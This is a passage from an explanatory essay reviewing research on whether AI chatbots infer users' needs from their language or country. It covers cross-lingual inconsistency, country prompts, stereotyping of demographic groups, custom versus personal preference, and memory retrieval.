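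That example also shows that it is useful to adjust AI to users' practical needs. The entrepreneur needed accurate information about local payment services, and a student in a country with few teachers needs a free tutor that knows the curriculum. Developers can meet these needs without a theory of national character, and doing so will also help a poor student in a rich country, whom a country prompt would miss.

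Coursework accounts for a larger share of AI conversations in poorer countries, but many conversations there are about other things, and coursework's share may fall as more people gain access. Inferring that people in these countries want only practical help would repeat the mistake that, in Arora's account, aid agencies made about internet users.

The evidence gives less support to assumptions that a particular use of AI belongs to a particular culture. The East Asian interviews don't show an unusual wish for companionship, and no region had a single hope that most of its Claude users shared. The most common concern overall was unreliability, which developers can reduce for everyone without first deciding what users in each region are like.

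## Can a model tell what users want from their language or country?

A chatbot can recommend a payment platform that works in Cameroon only if something indicates that the user is there. People often don't mention their country, so the model has to rely on the language they write in or a label the developer supplies. Models learn from text in which a language appears alongside the habits of its speakers, so a question in Spanish can get an answer specific to Mexico even without an instruction from the developer. Researchers call this implicit cultural personalisation.

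### Shakespeare in English, Cervantes in Spanish

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives an example of the problem in which the system prompt identifies the user as British. When the user asks in English about literature, the model names Shakespeare, but when the same user asks in Spanish, it names Cervantes.

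To measure such shifts, the researchers took multiple-choice questions about everyday life, removed every mention of a country, and asked models the questions in eight languages. For example, "What is the most popular sport in Mexico?" became "What is the most popular sport?" Each answer option came from a particular country, so the researchers could see which country's habits a model used as the default.

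They measured agreement across languages with a version of Fleiss's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. They then repeated the questions with a country prompt, which told the model to answer as a person from a given country, such as Mexico, and follow the customs there. The figures for the country prompt are averages over eight nationalities.

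| Model | Agreement without a country prompt | Agreement with a country prompt | Answers that matched the country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion parameters) | 0.31 | 0.32 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.41 | 0.42 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 58% |

Naming a country in the prompt raised agreement by less than 0.04 in every model, even though the language of the question shouldn't matter once a model is told which nationality to answer for.

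Some of the disagreement is not cultural. A model may understand Persian less well than English, and agreement was lower among the five languages with less text online. GPT-5.2 had also translated the answer options, and about 7 percent of the 240 samples checked had small discrepancies.

Resck and colleagues therefore looked inside the models. A language model passes each request through a series of layers, and each layer revises the result of the one before. The researchers converted the result after each layer into an answer, as if the model had stopped there, and noted which country the answer belonged to. In Llama, answers from the country they had paired with the language became much more common at around layers 22 to 25 of 32, where answers in different languages also began to agree more.

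The timing alone proves little. Early layers probably yield near-random guesses when researchers read them this way, so any answer the model finally favours will seem to emerge late. The comparison between languages is better evidence. For seven of the eight countries, Llama's choice of that country's answers rose fastest when the question was in the country's own language. But the extra rise across all layers was small, at 4.4 percentage points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 1.9 in Qwen. Resck and colleagues call this kind of personalisation a key driver of the inconsistency, but effects this small probably leave much of it unexplained.

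Llama's exception was Algeria, which the researchers had paired with Arabic, although Arabic does little to indicate Algeria in particular. In all three models, American answers gained the most when the question was in Arabic.

Resck and colleagues accept that adapting to the user's language is often right when the model knows nothing else about the user. Someone who asks in Korean what children usually eat for lunch at school, for example, may well want an answer about Korea. But this approach fails people whose language and country don't match, such as a Korean speaker in Los Angeles.

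The researchers also trained the models to prefer, in every language, the answer they already gave in most languages. This raised agreement across languages by 0.07 to 0.10. But higher agreement doesn't mean that answers fit the user's country better, because a model could give a Mexican user the American answer in all eight languages. In Llama, the share of answers that matched the country in the prompt fell from 50 to 43 percent, although a gentler version of the training recovered most of the loss.

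### When the local language gives a worse answer

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting models in Spanish made their answers about emotional expression less Latin American, the opposite of what we would expect if models associated Spanish with Latin America. The study started from a survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. The Latin Americans were more expressive overall and favoured emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, while the European Americans favoured emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger.

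The researchers told six models to answer the same survey as a Mexican, a Chilean or a European American, and wrote the Mexican and Chilean prompts in Spanish. All six models matched the human patterns more closely when those prompts were in English instead. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 portrayed Latin Americans as less expressive than European Americans when prompted in Spanish, but correctly portrayed them as more expressive when prompted in English.

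Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that English text contains more indirect information about Latin American culture than Spanish text does. English text may also contain the stereotype that Latin Americans are emotional, which happens to match this survey's results. If the models did better in English because they repeated that stereotype, they would do worse wherever it is false.

The models also portrayed European Americans inaccurately, despite the plentiful text about Americans. All six had them expressing connecting emotions more strongly than assertive ones, the reverse of what the survey found. The models also made each group too uniform. On the six-point scale, European Americans' ratings were as varied as if they had used 4.9 points equally often, compared with 2.8 for the models' imitations of them. These results show that a developer can't assume a model portrays Mexicans more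 accurately because it is writing in Spanish. The task was to imitate people, so it didn't measure how emotional users want a chatbot to be.

Stereotypes make a good test of local knowledge, because people in one country may recognise a stereotype that people in another do not. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 728 stereotypical statements, asking whether each was a recognised stereotype in the United States, the Netherlands or China. Each prompt named the country and came in English, Dutch and Chinese versions.

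For the Netherlands and China, models did significantly better in the local language than in English in 4 of 8 comparisons. But in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and country, the model did best in a language other than the local one. Even for American stereotypes, all four models did better in Dutch than in English.

The models' main error was to label almost everything a recognised stereotype. Spliethöver and colleagues read the explanations for American cases that the models had got wrong in English and right in Dutch. The English explanations were often generic, while the Dutch ones more often considered the country. This was true of 31 of GPT-5.2's 41 cases. The researchers suspect that safety training, which is probably strongest in English, interferes when a prompt contains offensive text. If so, the advantage of Dutch is unrelated to culture, and a developer who saw results improve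 in a local language could easily credit the improvement to local knowledge that the model doesn't have.

A model can also treat every user as American, even when there are signs that a user lives elsewhere. This is especially likely in English, because so many people outside the United States use it with AI. A developer who knows where a user lives can try to prevent this by naming the country in the prompt.

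### What a country prompt changes

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with country prompts such as "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question." The models answered the 24 questions that researchers use to calculate scores on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. For each country, Luther and Brown added up the differences between a model's scores and the country's real scores on six dimensions.

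When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models came closest to the United States, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 came closest to Iran. Neither Meta nor OpenAI designed its model for Iranian users, so this result is a reason for caution about the measure. Luther and Brown also added a constant to each dimension to centre the scores at about 50, and other constants would have changed the distances.

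Country prompts brought seven of the eight models closer to the six countries overall, while Llama moved further away. The average gap between model and country, across all models, countries and dimensions, shrank modestly from 28 points to 25, on dimensions that run roughly from 0 to 100.

Telling the eight models to answer as an average French person increased their total distance from France compared with using no country prompt. With the French prompt, all eight were closer to the United States than to France.

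No model came close to China, even though two of the eight were from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V3.1's distance from China's real scores depended on the country in the prompt:

| Country in the prompt | Total distance from China's scores | Average per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 258 | 43 |
| China | 180 | 30 |
| Iran | 171 | 29 |
| Japan | 159 | 26 |
| India | 134 | 22 |

The prompt for China helped, but the prompts for three other countries helped more. The model had apparently learned the general contrast between the West and everywhere else better than what distinguishes China. Luther and Brown conclude that a model's leanings reflect its training data rather than its country of origin, which fits the results for models built in India.

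All eight models now have successors, so the individual distances may be out of date. The prompts also asked the models to imitate an average citizen, but French people may not want a chatbot that talks like an average French person. A prompt may work better when it describes the situation as well as the country, as the prompts for the Japanese emails did.

### Pulled towards the centre of the group

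A developer could give the model a fuller description of the user. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 World Values Survey participants. Seven models predicted each person's answers to 55 questions, first with no information about the person and then with a profile of their age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In a third version, the models received a conversation in which the person asked for career or investment advice.

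The researchers measured fit as the correlation between the predicted answers and the person's real ones. They also calculated the share of people each model pulled towards the centre of their group, meaning that its predictions were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's real answers were. For comparison, they replaced each person's answers with those of another group member, which gave a share of about 50 percent.

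| Model | Fit: no information | Fit: profile | Fit: conversation | Pulled to centre: profile | Pulled to centre: conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
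| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

Profiles improved the fit for five of the seven models. Zhong and colleagues argue that the models did this by treating each person as the typical member of their group, which they call alignment by stereotyping. They recommend that developers rely on a user's conversation history instead of demographic labels.

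If two people are picked at random from a group, each is equally likely to be the one closer to the group's centre. Replacing each person with another member must therefore give a rate of about 50 percent in any group, so a fair model doesn't have to meet this baseline.

Suppose a model knows only someone's group and has to guess their answer on a ten-point scale. Write *σ*² for the variance of answers within the group. If the model guesses the group's average, its mean squared error is *σ*². If it guesses the answer of a random member, the error is 2*σ*², because the person and the random member both differ from the average. **The guess that pulls everyone to the centre has half the error of the guess that meets the baseline.**

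Even a model with good information would have a high rate. If its information explained half of the variation within the group, its best guesses would have only half the variance of the real answers, and over 55 questions most people would count as pulled towards the centre. A rate of 83 percent is therefore partly what we should expect from sensible guesses based on little information.

The results for conversations support this reading. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 80.8 to 32.4 percent, but its fit also fell, from 0.61 to 0.56, below the 0.58 it achieved with no information. Its answers moved away from the centre of the group without getting closer to the person. The likely reason is that GPT-5 played the user in these conversations from the same profile, so it had to invent any further detail, and invented details can't reveal a real person's values. GPT-5.1's rate also dropped suddenly. In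 the conversations about careers, it was still 80.5 percent after three exchanges and fell to 23.6 percent only with all five.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 real conversations from PRISM. Three of the four models again moved away from the group's centre, but the researchers measured only that distance, not whether the answers became more accurate.

But missing information doesn't explain everything. With a profile, the smaller Qwen model pulled 69.4 percent of people towards their group's centre, but its fit got worse. Five of the seven models also exaggerated the differences between groups, four of them by about 40 percent or more. The best guess from a group label would reproduce the real differences, so the exaggeration is stronger evidence of stereotyping than the pull towards the centre. The differences in GPT-5.1's answers, however, were about 5 percent smaller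 than the real ones.

Adjusting 40 percent too far can still improve the average fit, because an adjustment helps until it reaches twice the true shift. The fit gets worse for people who differ from their group. A model that has only a profile can't identify these people, even if it estimates the group's shift accurately, so developers should treat its result as a provisional guess about the user. The profiles in this study gave only the person's continent, and giving the country might have improved the guesses somewhat.

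### When a model puts custom first

A guess based on a user's region does more harm when it outweighs what the user has already said. Borah and colleagues tested for this with PACT, the set of scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. In one, the model has to choose whether a visitor to an American restaurant should tip the customary 15 to 20 percent or round the bill to the nearest dollar, as the visitor prefers.

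The country in the scenario affected the models' choices by 7.8 percent, compared with 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender. The models allowed personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and followed custom more often in Asian and Middle Eastern settings. A person who wants to do things their own way could therefore get less support from a model if they live in Seoul than if they live in Chicago.

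Some of that difference may be appropriate, because the scenarios involve different customs and some customs matter more than others. Country also had the strongest influence on the choices of the 200 people in the human study. Borah and colleagues asked the models the same questions as the participants to find out whether the models went too far. Qwen, Llama and GPT-5.4-mini followed custom more often than people did. OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, favoured personal preferences much more than people did. DeepSeek and Mistral came closest to the human rate.

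If 70 percent of people would follow a custom, a model that always follows it matches the majority every time but gives the wrong answer to three people in ten. GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority's choice most often, yet was among the models that followed custom too much. The models were also poor at identifying which scenarios divide people. The highest correlation between the variation in a model's answers and the disagreement among participants was 0.24.

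This weakness matters most for local users, because people agreed least about their own country's customs. When a model's output presents such a custom as a firm rule, it is closer to an outsider's view than a resident's.

Telling a model the participant's country, age and gender didn't reliably help. Qwen's average error in predicting how often people would allow the preference fell from about 19 to 15 percentage points, but DeepSeek's rose from about 9 to 13. The test was limited because all the scenarios were in English, GPT-4o made up the personal preferences, and apart from GPT-5.4-mini, the models in the main comparison had no more than 8 billion parameters. The models also had only two options, so they couldn't suggest a compromise, such as explaining the preference to the host.

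### Complaints from Latin American users

In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on how users react when a chatbot tries to speak for their country, which benchmarks can't show. The 605 participants, 316 from the United States and 289 from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua, each talked with Llama in their own language for 10 to 15 rounds about an issue such as abortion or genetically modified food.

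The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the chatbot. One presented the range of opinions in the participant's own country, another did the same for a different country, and the third kept defending a single opinion without any cultural background. Participants could label the chatbot's answers, with options including "culturally knowledgeable", "culturally unknowledgeable" and "disrespectful".

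Latin Americans were more likely than Americans to label the answers as lacking cultural knowledge, even when the system prompt told the model to represent views from their country. One Brazilian complained of a "lack of knowledge" and compared an answer to an essay for the national school-leaving exam. Among Americans, but not Latin Americans, the open-minded versions were also indirectly linked to greater empathy with other cultures, through enjoyment of the conversation.

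The experiment shows that naming a country and using its language don't guarantee an answer that people there find knowledgeable. It can't show why, because the researchers could randomly assign the chatbot but not the participant's region, and language varied with region. Llama may have written worse Spanish and Portuguese than English, or the Latin American participants may have been stricter judges of any chatbot. Some complaints also had little to do with culture. For example, a Colombian wanted more about farmers' incomes and access to foreign markets, which an American farmer might have requested too.

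Villanueva and colleagues didn't test an open-minded version without a country instruction, so the results don't show whether the instruction helped, did nothing or made matters worse. Latin Americans also used the "disrespectful" label more often, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.043) and could be chance, since there were eight labels to compare. They tested one model and combined results from four countries with different politics and two languages between them, so a developer couldn't use the results to decide what to change for Nicaragua.

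### Asking, offering settings and remembering

Developers don't have to guess from a user's country when they can get information from the user, most simply by asking. In the example of formality in two countries, country explained about 4 percent of the variation in what people wanted. The share that a question explains is the square of the correlation between people's answers and their real preferences. A rather poor question, with a correlation of 0.2, would therefore be as useful as perfect knowledge of both countries' averages, and one with a correlation of 0.5 would explain 25 percent.

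Someone who wants a quick translation doesn't want to answer questions about their preferences first, and people can't always say in advance how warm or direct they would like a chatbot to be. Asking makes sense when the answer would change the advice and a mistake would matter. A chatbot planning a dinner can ask which foods the guests avoid, which is more useful than guessing about religion from the user's country and also covers allergies.

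Settings, such as OpenAI's for tone, take less of the user's time and suit stable preferences. But they help only people who find them and know what to change, and a warmth slider doesn't indicate that the user lives in Egypt. Settings also can't cover every conflict between custom and preference, because what people want may depend on the host, the meal and how hungry they are.

A chatbot that remembers a user's past requests could infer their country, work and tastes without forms or menus. But memory systems often fail to find the relevant remark, because they usually search for past conversations that resemble the current request, and the remark may be in a conversation about something else. If a user asks for nacho toppings, for example, an earlier remark that reveals their religion could be relevant.

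*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,936 requests, each paired with a long conversation history. The hardest cases depended on the user's location, religion or culture, or age, which are the facts a regional adjustment tries to guess. In these cases, the best of five memory systems had a relevant conversation among its top five results only about 3 percent of the time. Over the whole test, even GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave responses that suited the user only about half the time.

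The researchers made the test difficult on purpose by choosing the relevant conversations that least resembled the request and surrounding them with irrelevant ones that resembled it closely. Ordinary conversation histories should be easier to search, but Okite and colleagues show that a developer can't assume a chatbot will work out where someone lives just because the information is in its memory.

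Remembering facts about a user can also make a chatbot rely more on group labels. In a small test, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a profile together with true statements about the person's values, such as "this user strongly values family". The share of people for whom its predictions were pulled towards their group's centre rose from 81 to 93 percent. They give no figure for how well the predictions fit in this test, so the fit may have improved or worsened. Remembering a guess about a user is riskier than remembering a user's statement, because users can't correct an inference they never see. Developers could reduce this risk by letting users see and edit what the chatbot has stored about them.

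None of these methods works before the user has said anything about themselves. Until then, a chatbot can reasonably base its first reply on the language of the request, and use a known location for prices, laws and emergency numbers. It should set either aside as soon as the user provides better information. If a user in Seoul writes that they prefer to speak plainly to their boss, the chatbot can explain how the boss might react and help them do it, without assuming that they should follow Korean custom.
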